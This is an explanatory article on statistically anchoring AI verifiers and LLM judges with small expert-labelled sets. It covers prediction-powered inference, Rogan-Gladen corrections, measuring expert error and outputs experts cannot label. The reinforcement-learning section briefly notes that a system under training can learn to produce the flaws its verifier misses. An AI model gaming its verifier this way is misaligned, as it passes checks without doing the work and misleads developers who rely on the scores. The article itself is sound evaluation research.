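# Anchoring automated verifiers when experts cannot reliably label the outputs

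## What a trusted labelled set does for an automated verifier

An automated verifier is a model, a program, or a mix of the two that judges the work of an AI system, such as a language model that grades essays or a suite of tests that code must pass. Developers use verifiers because AI systems produce far more than people can read. They find out how far they can rely on a verifier by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on a small number of outputs.

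In an invented example, a language model has written 10,400 solutions to graduate physics problems, and its developer wants to know what share are right. Two physicists have time to mark 400, so the developer draws 400 at random and the physicists label each one right or wrong. A second language model, working from a marking guide, accepts or rejects all 10,400. It accepts 70% of the 10,000 solutions that no physicist has read.

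The 70% figure alone describes only the verifier. The developer needs the 400 labels to draw a conclusion about the solutions from it. The labelled outputs form the trusted set, a small collection of outputs whose expert labels are treated as true, though this assumption can be generous for hard outputs. Anchoring a verifier means measuring its errors on the trusted set and using them to correct or limit the conclusions drawn from its other verdicts. Those conclusions are about the target population, which is all the outputs the developer wants to make a claim about. Here, that is everything this model writes in answer to problems of this kind.

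### Measuring the verifier's errors

Suppose the 400 labelled solutions come out like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: right | 236 | 12 | 248 |
| Experts: wrong | 48 | 104 | 152 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

So 62% of the solutions are right and the verifier accepts 71%. False accepts make up 12% of all 400 and false rejects 3%.

Four standard quantities describe the same table separately for right and wrong outputs. Sensitivity is the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, here 236 of 248, or 95.2%. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, here 104 of 152, or 68.4%. The false reject rate is one minus sensitivity (4.8%), and the false accept rate is one minus specificity (31.6%). The false accept rate is easy to confuse with the 12% of all outputs that are wrong but accepted (48 of 400). A developer can correctly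 report that the verifier wrongly accepts 12% of solutions even though it accepts almost a third of the wrong ones.

Youden's J combines both kinds of error into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A verifier that accepts everything agrees with the physicists on 62% of this trusted set but has a J of 0. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.64.

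Real verifiers are often worse than that. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured J between 0.09 and 0.67. The same judge's J could vary widely depending on which model wrote the answers. Gemma 4 31B, judging biology, reached 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Verifiers also have trouble matching human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, a 2026 paper on filtering a verifier's labels, GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human choices between two chatbot answers.

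The share of outputs that a verifier accepts depends on its error rates as well as on the share that is right:

acceptance = (share right × sensitivity) + (share wrong × false accept rate)

The raw figure is too high when most outputs are wrong, because the verifier makes more false accepts than false rejects, and too low when nearly all are right, because it makes more false rejects. With the error rates in the example, the two effects cancel when about 87% of outputs are right, so below that level the raw figure overstates the model's accuracy. Collecting more verdicts would only narrow the interval around a biased estimate, and the raw 70% already has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of only half a percentage point.

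### Two corrections

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, the formula is short:

estimate = mean verdict on the pool + mean of (expert label − verdict) on the trusted set

The verifier accepts 70% of the pool. On the trusted set, it accepts 71% of the outputs, while the physicists judge 62% to be right. Subtracting this nine-point gap gives an estimate that 70 − 9 = 61% of the pool is right. Survey statisticians have long known this method as the difference estimator.

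The standard error has one part for each set of outputs:

standard error = √(D/n + V/N)

D is the variance of the expert-minus-verdict difference, V the variance of the verdicts, n the number of labelled outputs and N the size of the pool. In the example, D is 0.142 and V is 0.21, so the standard error is √(0.142/400 + 0.21/10,000), or about 1.9 points. The 400 labels alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Without the verifier, the physicists would have had to mark about 630 solutions to get the standard error down to 1.9 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so even a pool of a million verdicts would leave the standard error at about 1.9 points.

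The Rogan-Gladen estimator is older. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges. It solves the acceptance equation above for the share that is right:

estimate = (acceptance on the pool + specificity − 1) / J

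In the example, this is (0.70 + 0.684 − 1) / 0.636, or about 60.4%. Dividing by J also increases the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of roughly 2.8 points, which is larger than the standard error from the 400 labels alone.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance on the pool | 70.0% | 0.5 |
| Expert labels alone | 62.0% | 2.4 |
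| Prediction-powered inference | 61.0% | 1.9 |
| Its tuned version, PPI++ | 61.3% | 1.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60.4% | 2.8 |

The corrected figures differ because each method starts from the physicists' 62% and subtracts a different multiple of the one-point gap between the verifier's acceptance rates on the trusted set (71%) and the pool (70%). Prediction-powered inference subtracts exactly one point. Rogan-Gladen subtracts 1/J times the gap, or 1.57 points. PPI++ uses the multiple that minimizes the variance, here about 0.7. If both sets are random draws from one population, a one-point gap is mostly chance, since the acceptance rate on 400 outputs has a standard error of 2.3 points, and multiplying the gap by 1.57 mostly amplifies noise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove more generally that with a randomly drawn trusted set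 and large samples, prediction-powered inference is never less precise than Rogan-Gladen, and the two tie only when the verifier makes no mistakes.

The difference grows quickly as J falls. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested both methods on real human preferences between chatbots, with 40 to 50 labels per comparison. On a 100-point scale, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

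Rogan-Gladen is useful when the trusted set is not a random draw from the target population, for example when the developer labelled 400 solutions last spring and the model has improved since. The gap in acceptance then reflects a real change, and if the verifier's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, dividing by J recovers that change in full. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true share in the pool at 50% and varying it in the trusted set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, but prediction-powered inference did not. Rogan-Gladen assumes transfer, meaning that error rates measured on one group of outputs hold on another. Fiedler's biology figures, where J changed with the model under test, give reason to doubt this assumption by default.

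Plain prediction-powered inference can also be less precise than the labels alone. Chen and colleagues measured a specificity of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.64 for GPT-5.2 when it predicted human choices between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. With a verifier that weak in the physics example, where 45% of solutions are right, the formula gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, against 2.5 from the labels alone. PPI++ avoids most of this loss by shrinking its multiple to about 0.14, so it nearly ignores the verifier. A poor verifier therefore saves the developer almost no expert time. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with Rogan-Gladen. On chatbot preferences, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the method to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

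### What prediction-powered inference requires

The method gives valid intervals even when the verifier is inaccurate, though the intervals are then wide. Their validity depends on how the developer collected the data, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirements to three conditions.

The labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same population. In the example, the developer ensured this by drawing the 400 at random. If the physicists had chosen which solutions to mark, they might have skipped the long ones, and nine points would then be the verifier's error on short solutions. Most versions of the method for AI evaluation also assume that the rule for choosing what to label does not depend on the labels already collected, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026),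 although newer variants relax this assumption.

A verifier's measured error is reliable only if it comes from labels that nobody used to build the verifier. For a language model with a marking guide, building includes more than training. If the developer rewrites the guide until the verdicts match the 400 labels, or tries six judges and keeps the one that agrees best, the measured error on those 400 will be too low. Song and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on housing data, with predictions from a model that had learned partly from the same labels. For several of the quantities they estimated, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only about 50% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by holding back some labels to measure error, or by fitting on some of the labels, measuring error on the rest, and repeating until every label has served in both roles.

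The verifier must receive complete inputs for every output. If it receives full solutions for the 400 labelled outputs but truncated ones for part of the pool, the developer has measured the errors of one procedure and applied them to another.

Only the last of these conditions is easy to check from the data. A developer can compare the two sets on visible features such as length or topic, but must label some of the unlabelled outputs to see whether the verifier errs more often on them. A narrow interval does not show that the conditions hold. Song and colleagues warn against treating it even as evidence that the predictions are accurate, and in the housing experiment the intervals were narrowest where reusing labels did the most harm.

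### An average is not a verdict

After the correction, the developer knows that about 61% of the solutions are right, but has no better idea than before which ones. On the trusted set, 48 of the 284 accepted solutions (17%) were wrong, so the 7,000 accepted solutions in the pool should include nearly 1,200 wrong ones, labelled "accept" like the rest. The errors may also cluster. If all 48 false accepts were solutions to fluid dynamics problems, the 61% estimate would still be correct, but the verifier would be useless for checking solutions in that field.

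The prediction-powered correction adjusts the average of the verdicts without correcting individual ones. This hardly matters for a published score, which is an average, but it matters a good deal when the verdicts serve as rewards in training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer samples several solutions to the same problem and rewards each one according to the verifier. The developer then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the solutions that scored above average more likely. Each verdict therefore affects which solutions the training favours. Subtracting nine points from every reward, which is all the correction could do, would change nothing, because the group's mean would also fall by nine points.

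What does count is J on the problem at hand. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the probability p that the system writes a wrong solution to a given problem and derive how it changes over training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong solutions disappear over training, and a noisier verifier only slows this down. Training has no systematic effect when J is zero, and it makes the system worse when J is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this on Python tasks with a three-billion-parameter model and deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as predicted.

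The reassuring half of that result may not hold for real verifiers, because the noise in the experiment was synthetic. A real verifier tends to make the same mistake whenever the same flaw appears, and a system under training can learn to produce that flaw. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are open to exploitation and that error rates may drift during training. The trusted set also gives J averaged over many problems, but the equation needs J for each problem. A verifier with an average J of 0.64 can sit at or below zero on some group of problems without anyone noticing. For one of Fiedler's judges, marking one model's biology answers, the 95% interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so even its sign was uncertain.

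Developers can build a verifier's measured error rates into the training step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a 2025 paper on small models that solve mathematics problems, does this for both false accepts and false rejects. The correction applies to the expected update, so an individual wrong solution that the verifier wrongly accepted still counts as a pass. The correction is also only as good as the error rates, which are measured on outputs whose correct verdict is known.

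### How a task outruns its labellers

Everything so far relied on the physicists being able to mark any solution drawn at random. An output is labellable if the available experts can judge it at a measured and acceptable error rate. We assumed that all 400 solutions in the example were labellable, but many of the outputs that developers now most want to verify are not. This happens in three ways.

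Some outputs are too long for an expert to label reliably. An agent that works on a code base for two days may leave a record of several thousand actions, and a reviewer with a free afternoon can read perhaps a tenth of them. Other outputs are too specialised, such as a proof in a corner of number theory that thirty people in the world can follow, none of whom works for the developer. Others are too new. If a model proposes a mechanism for a chemical reaction that no laboratory has studied, the best chemist available can say whether the mechanism is plausible, but nobody will know whether it is right until somebody runs the experiment.

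## Finding out where expert labels stop being reliable

Before anchoring a verifier on hard outputs, a developer has to sort the target population by how fully the available experts can label each output. Experts can label some outputs fully and others only in part. For example, a physicist may be unable to say whether a forty-page derivation is right but be sure that its third step is sound. That judgment is a partial label because it narrows the verdict without settling it. For the remaining outputs, experts can offer only an impression.

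Whether an output can be reliably labelled depends on the expert as well as the output. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers on some of the research-level problems. He said that none was really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. By hiring the right specialist, a developer can therefore get reliable labels for outputs that other experts could not label.

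Developers can start by asking experts which outputs they can judge. They also need to measure how reliable the labels are, because an expert who has overlooked a flaw usually feels as sure as one who has checked a sound argument.

### Measuring the experts

The easiest measurement is how long a full check takes, compared with the time the developer can pay for. If a physics solution takes 20 minutes to check, checking 400 takes about 133 hours. At three hours each, checking them takes 1,200 hours, or about four months of full-time work for two physicists. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a researcher in the relevant branch needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. Checking may be faster than solving, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* still calls checking proofs written in ordinary language "extremely labor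 intensive".

A developer can test whether a time limit makes expert labels less accurate. The experts record a verdict when the budgeted time runs out, then carry on until they are satisfied, and the developer counts how many verdicts change. This test misses errors by experts who are satisfied too early. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that language models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. An expert who skims that calculation will finish on time with the wrong label.

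Repeat labeling reveals some of these mistakes. Two experts label the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts, and the developer counts the disagreements. Whenever they disagree on a right-or-wrong question, one of them is mistaken, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 18% of outputs, they are wrong at least 9% of the time on average. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each expert is wrong 10% of the time.

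Even perfect agreement between experts puts no upper limit on their error rate, since two physicists from the same school may both accept an approximation that fails in the case at hand. Disagreement can come from an unclear standard as well as from expert error. When mathematicians graded AI proofs for the First Proof project, a proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and Scientific American reports that some proofs were borderline. The developer should settle such a standard before treating disagreement as expert error.

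Developers can measure how often experts are right by using hard items whose correct verdict is known from how they were made or from a later outcome. The developer mixes these items, unmarked, into the experts' ordinary work and counts the mistakes. Wrong items matter most, because experts who accept everything would score perfectly on the right ones. But the samples are usually small. If physicists catch all of 20 wrong solutions, their false accept rate could still be almost 14%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. The results are also weak evidence about the target population if the items' flaws are easier to spot than the ones AI systems produce.

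### Labels that later review overturned

The remaining measurement is the share of labels that a later, more thorough review overturns. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, where an expert writes a reference answer in advance and a program or model checks every output against it. A wrong reference answer is a wrong label, and it affects the marking of every system that attempts the question.

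FrontierMath's problems were well protected against this. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the benchmark, and other experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an estimate of 7% for the original release.

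In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. It published the corrected set on 12 June. It had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had errors.

The benchmark had grown since the subsample was taken, so this figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 5%. But the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling, and it suggests that repeat review by specialists had missed most of the errors. This may be because reviewers who read the author's solution tend to follow the author's reasoning. The notices don't include the share of flags that were false alarms, so we can't tell from them how reliable the AI-assisted review was on its own.

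Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions across many subjects, did no better. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-checked it in two stages. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and worked solution separately. Several language models also attempted every question, with eight samples, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer. In-house experts weighed this evidence and passed an item unchanged only if they found no problem with the question or the answer.

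In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for items that looked fixable. Models suggested further repairs, and the in-house experts chose the final version. If they could not settle an item, they left it in an "uncertain" set.

| Benchmark | Items | Unchanged | Revised | Removed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 172 | 123 | 5 removed |
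| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 31 | 12 | 7 removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 668 | 1,143 | 689 unresolved |

The hardest FrontierMath problems had errors about as often as the rest (38% against 43%), but Epoch removed 14% of the hardest problems and under 2% of the others. If Epoch removed the problems it could not repair, difficulty affected how hard errors were to fix more than how often they occurred. For Humanity's Last Exam, the 1,143 revisions outnumber the wrong answers, because some of the defects the team classified are only in the worked solution.

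Wrong reference answers had lowered the models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath, though their ranking stayed similar. Zhai and colleagues found that eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

These error rates do not directly apply to experts who label AI outputs. A benchmark author chooses a question in their own field and knows how it was built, so their answer should be more reliable than another expert's judgement of an AI's argument. But the author has to produce a complete answer, while a labeller can sometimes reject an output after finding one flaw. Still, the benchmarks show that specialist authorship and peer review are not enough to make a label trustworthy.

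Later review can miss errors that its reviewers are unable to recognize. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, report that their verification system certified nine answers that disagreed with the reference answers to items that had passed the HLE-Verified check unchanged. Four language-model judges reviewed the nine disputes. They consistently supported the reference answer in one case and the system's answer in two, while the other six remained ambiguous. This is weak evidence, since the judges were models and the researchers were testing their own system, but it suggests that some of the surviving labels are still open to dispute.

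AI-assisted review can also shift labels towards a model's answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. A language-model review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and 3 removals. The authors later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Those corrections may well all be right, but a review prompted by disagreement with a model will rarely find a mistake the model also makes.

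The same thing can happen to a trusted set. In the physics example, the verifier and the physicists disagree on 60 of the 400 solutions. If the physicists re-examine only those 60 and reverse 20 labels, agreement rises from 85% to 90%, but nobody has checked the other 340 for mistakes the verifier and the physicists share. The developer should therefore also send a random sample of the agreements for review, without telling the reviewers which cases were disagreements.

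### What a wrong label does to the anchor

If the experts' labels are wrong, the verifier's measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the experts, not how often it is wrong. Rejecting an output for a flaw the experts missed counts as a false reject, while accepting that output counts as correct.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to correct for this when the experts' own error rates are known. They treat the expert as another imperfect test, so the correction has the same form as Rogan-Gladen:

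share right = (share labelled right − expert false accept rate) / (expert sensitivity − expert false accept rate)

Suppose the physicists label every correct solution right, but also label one in ten wrong solutions right. They labelled 62% of the trusted set right, so the corrected share of correct solutions is (0.62 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 57.8%. Prediction-powered inference needs the same adjustment, because it estimates the share that the physicists would label right. Its estimate falls from 61% to 56.7%.

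The experts' error rates are also estimates. If the one-in-ten figure came from 30 solutions known to be wrong, the standard error of the estimate from the 400 labels alone would rise from 2.4 points to about 3.7. More labels from the same physicists could not bring it below 2.6 points, because their reliability would still be uncertain. If nobody has measured that reliability, one label per output is not enough to determine what share of outputs is correct. Choi and colleagues conclude that the developer then needs repeated or adjudicated labels, or further assumptions.

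Correcting the verifier's error rates takes two equations. Let A be the share of all outputs that are right and accepted by the verifier, and B the share that are wrong and accepted:

accepted and labelled right = (expert sensitivity × A) + (expert false accept rate × B)

accepted and labelled wrong = ((1 − expert sensitivity) × A) + ((1 − expert false accept rate) × B)

In the example, outputs that the verifier accepted made up 71% of the trusted set: 59% were labeled "right" and 12% were labeled "wrong". Solving gives A = 0.577 and B = 0.133. Dividing A by the share that is right (0.578) gives a sensitivity of 99.8%, and dividing B by the share that is wrong (0.422) gives a false accept rate of 31.6%.

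These equations hold only if expert and verifier err independently given the truth. The verifier must be no more likely to accept a wrong solution when the physicists also accepted it, or to reject a right solution when they also rejected it. With a one-in-ten miss rate, about 17 solutions in the trusted set are wrong but labelled right. If the errors are independent, the verifier rejects about 12 of those 17, which accounts for all 12 of its apparent false rejects. If the verifier also misses the flaws in all 17, the 12 solutions it rejected are right, and the false rejects are real.

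| | No correction | Corrected, errors independent | Verifier accepts all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 62.0% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| False accept rate | 31.6% | 31.6% | 38.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the last case, the correction moves J further from its true value of 0.56, raising it from 0.64 to 0.68. The corrected share of right solutions is still sound because it uses only the physicists' error rates and does not assume independence.

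The expert's and verifier's mistakes are not independent if both find the same solutions hard, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the wrong solutions contain obvious flaws that both always catch. The other half contain subtle flaws, which the physicists miss 20% of the time and the verifier 60%, independently of each other. Over all wrong solutions, the physicists miss 10% and the verifier 30%. If their mistakes were independent overall, both would miss the same flaw in 3% of wrong solutions, but here they do so in 6% (half of 20% × 60%). A verifier that has learned from the experts' writing, or that follows their marking guide, probably shares more of their mistakes than that.

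Applying the correction separately to easy and hard outputs would help, but it requires the experts' error rates on each, which are least certain for the hard outputs. An impossible result can sometimes reveal a bad assumption. For example, assuming that the physicists passed 15% of wrong solutions would give the verifier a sensitivity of 103%. Unless the excess were due to chance in a small sample, either the 15% figure or the independence assumption would be wrong. A result below 100%, however, does not show that the errors are independent.

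### Drawing the boundary

The developer can group outputs by features that anyone can see without judging correctness, such as length and subfield, and decide for each group whether experts can label it reliably. To do this, the developer measures the experts' error rate on a random sample from each group. A group counts as labellable only if the upper end of the uncertainty interval for that error rate is below a limit fixed in advance.

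The limit on how many wrong solutions the physicists may pass should depend on the claim their labels will support. If 40% of solutions are wrong and the developer will tolerate a three-point overestimate of the share that is right, the physicists may pass at most 7.5% of the wrong ones. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to catch all of 39 known-wrong solutions, or all but one of 62. Measuring a good verifier requires a stricter limit. If the verifier passes only 5% of wrong solutions and the physicists pass 7.5%, the physicists will be mistaken in more than half of the cases where the two disagree about a wrong solution, even if their errors are independent.

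When experts fail the test on a group of outputs, the developer can try asking them a narrower question, such as whether a particular step is sound. If they pass the same test on that question, they can label the group in part. If they don't, or if there are too few known-answer items to run the test, the group counts as one the experts cannot label. High agreement between experts can support including a group, but should not replace the test.

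Experts also need permission to answer "cannot judge", including within a labellable group. A forced guess would enter the trusted set looking like any other label. The HLE-Verified team kept its 689 unresolved items and gave each one a source of uncertainty and a tag for the expertise needed to resolve it. Some of those items needed an outside reference or divided the experts, while others fell outside the reviewers' fields. A developer can keep a similar record for every output drawn:

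| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Selection | The output's group and its chance of being drawn |
| Outcome | Right, wrong, partial label, cannot judge, or never opened |
| Reason for a missing verdict | Too little time, wrong speciality, experts disagree, unclear question, needs an experiment |
| What would settle it | A named speciality, a reference, or an estimate of further hours |
| Effort | Who examined the output and for how long |
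| Verifier's verdict | Stored for every output, but hidden from the experts until they have answered |

The developer should record "cannot judge" and "never opened" separately. Another week of work might be enough to label an output that nobody opened, but one that a specialist returned as unjudgeable after six hours probably needs a different kind of evidence. The developer should not replace either with an easier output to bring the trusted set back up to 400, because the share of sampled outputs without a label determines how far the final estimate could be wrong.

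## What the correction still guarantees when the hardest outputs have no labels

If the trusted set leaves out the outputs that experts could not label, the guarantee of prediction-powered inference applies only to the outputs they could label. The formula still returns an estimate and an interval for the whole pool, and a reader cannot tell from either that the hardest outputs were left out.

Suppose the two physicists can label only 6,000 of the 10,000 solutions in the pool. The other 4,000 are long derivations in a subfield neither of them knows. The developer draws solutions at random for the trusted set, replacing any that the physicists cannot judge, until 400 have labels. Those 400 give the same table as before, with 62% right and 71% accepted.

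| | Labellable | Not labellable | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Verifier accepts | 71% | 68.5% | 70% |
| Truly right | 62% | 30% | 49.2% |
| Expert labels | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The developer can observe or estimate every figure here except the 30% and the 49.2%. Subtracting nine points from 70% again gives 61%, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. The true value, 49.2%, is about six standard errors below that estimate.

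On the 4,000 hard solutions, the verifier still accepts 95% of the right ones, but also 57% of the wrong ones, up from 32%. Its overall acceptance rate hardly changes, because the extra false accepts offset the smaller share of right solutions. If the false accept rate had stayed at 32%, the verifier would have accepted only 51% of the hard solutions, and the developer might have noticed the drop.

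More labels of the same kind make the estimate more misleading. With 4,000 labels instead of 400 on the solutions experts can label reliably, the interval would shrink to 1.5 points either way but stay centred near 61%.

### What the labels leave open

Without any assumption about the hard solutions, the developer can write the share that is right as a sum with one unknown, q, the share of hard solutions that are right:

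share right = (0.6 × 0.62) + (0.4 × q)

The total is between 37.2%, if none of the hard solutions are right, and 77.2%, if all of them are. These bounds are 40 points apart because 40% of the pool has no labels, and more labels from the other 60% cannot narrow that gap. Sampling error in the 62% adds about two points at each end.

The verdicts on the hard solutions don't narrow the bounds either. The verifier accepted 68.5% of them, which could happen if all were wrong and its false accept rate was 68.5%, or if all were right and its sensitivity was 68.5%.

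Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a cleverer algorithm would not help when judges report a probability that an answer is right. They imagine two situations with the same labelled data and the same unlabelled answers, but a quarter of the unlabelled answers are right in one and three quarters are right in the other. Any procedure receives identical data in both, so it must return the same probability, which will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

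The developer can still calculate how much the conclusion depends on the verifier's accuracy on the hard solutions, where nobody can check it. The table below varies the false accept rate on these solutions, under the assumption that sensitivity stays at 95.2%.

| Assumed false accept rate on hard solutions | Hard solutions right | Whole pool right |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6% (as on the trusted set) | 58.1% | 60.4% |
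| 40% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 53.6% |
| 57.1% (the true rate) | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| 65% | 11.6% | 41.8% |

The claim that most of the solutions are right holds as long as the false accept rate on the hard ones stays below about 56%. A developer may be able to argue from other evidence that the rate is below that limit, and readers can see which assumption the claim depends on. Song and colleagues note that this kind of sensitivity analysis is well developed for missing data in general, but nobody has yet built it systematically into prediction-powered inference.

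### Missing labels and overlap

How much a developer can recover depends on why the labels are missing. If the developer picks solutions at random and the physicists label every one picked, the remaining labels are missing completely at random, as plain prediction-powered inference assumes.

A weaker condition, called "missing at random", holds when the chance of getting a label depends only on features that the developer can observe. Suppose the physicists mark a random 10% of the short solutions and a random 2% of the long ones. The trusted set then contains too many short solutions, but the developer can correct for this by weighting each label by one over its chance of selection, so that a label on a short solution counts 10 times and a label on a long one 50 times. Several newer versions of prediction-powered inference use such weights.

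Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of output has some chance of getting a label. If the physicists mark none of the long solutions, those solutions have no labels to weight. In the example, length and subfield alone decide which solutions the physicists can label, so the labels are formally missing at random. The estimate is still 12 points too high because there is no overlap.

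Afrin and Shihab's experiments show how much weighting depends on overlap. They had language models state how likely an answer was to be right, fitted a curve on one task to correct those probabilities, and applied the curve to another task. When they constructed a shift in which the two sets of answers overlapped, weighting cut the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.324 to 0.256, about as good as the ideal weights. Between real tasks, such as mathematics problems and summaries, a simple text classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. The estimated weights were nearly equal, and the error was 0.362 with or without them. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to a lack of overlap in the word counts they used, and leave open whether a richer description of the text would do better.

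Labels on other outputs cannot replace the missing labels on the hardest ones. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Accessibility*, describe a hospital study that checks records from one group of patients but draws conclusions about two. Checking more records from the first group makes the estimated rate for that group more precise but provides no information about the second. They also audited an image classifier that had to work on both upright and rotated pictures of clothing. Under their assumed limit on how much the error rates for the two kinds of picture could differ, labeling both kinds achieved the required precision, but no number of labels on upright pictures alone did.

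A few labels on the hardest outputs can therefore improve the estimate more than thousands of labels on the others. If the developer hired a specialist to label 25 randomly chosen hard physics solutions, the combined estimate would have an interval of roughly 8 points either way. That is twice as wide as the original interval, but it would be centred on the true value on average.

The hardest case is when labels are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of getting a label depends on what the label would be, even among outputs that look alike. Physicists may quickly confirm a clean, correct derivation but give up on one with a tangled error. Among solutions of the same length and subfield, those without labels would then be wrong more often, so weighting by length and subfield can't correct for the missing labels.

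Song and colleagues simulated this problem with their housing data. They made homes above a price threshold two, five or ten times as likely to get a label, then estimated how price related to income, night-time lighting and road length. All five versions of prediction-powered inference they tried gave biased estimates, as did the labels alone, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Because this was a regression on house prices, the size of the bias is little guide to its size for verifiers, but the cause is the same. In the example, ignoring the verifier and reporting the physicists' 62% would be no safer than reporting 61%.

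Comparing the visible features of the two groups cannot rule this out. Song and colleagues call the requirement that both groups come from the same population "largely untestable in practice". In the example, acceptance rates of 71% and 68.5% would probably reassure most people.

### Borrowing error rates from the labelled part

The developer may not need labels on the hard solutions. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of right outputs changes, as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same. The physicists could therefore measure those rates on solutions they understand and apply them to the rest. This would require a wrong solution to have the same chance of passing whether it is two pages long or forty.

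The Rogan-Gladen correction would solve the problem if that condition held, but in the example it doesn't. The correction estimates that 60.4% of the solutions in the pool are right, which is hardly better than the estimate from prediction-powered inference. For the hard solutions alone, it estimates 58%, when only 30% are right.

Fiedler derives how large this error is when a developer borrows error rates measured elsewhere:

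error = [(share right × change in sensitivity) − (share wrong × change in specificity)] / J

The changes are the true values for the new outputs minus the borrowed values, and J is the borrowed Youden's J. For the hard solutions, sensitivity is unchanged and specificity is 25.5 points lower, so the error is 0.7 × 0.255 / 0.636, or 28 points. Dividing by J means that the same change produces a larger error when the verifier is weaker.

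Fiedler tested borrowed error rates on MMLU-Pro by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as a developer might when there is no budget to label a new model's answers.

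On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The corrected comparison put it 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points behind with Gemma 4 31B, and both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. The uncorrected verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, but only by 12 or 13 points, so the correction made the error larger. The main cause was that the judges' sensitivity differed between the two models. Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and the Rogan-Gladen correction lowered Gemma 3's estimated accuracy as if the extra rejections came from more wrong answers.

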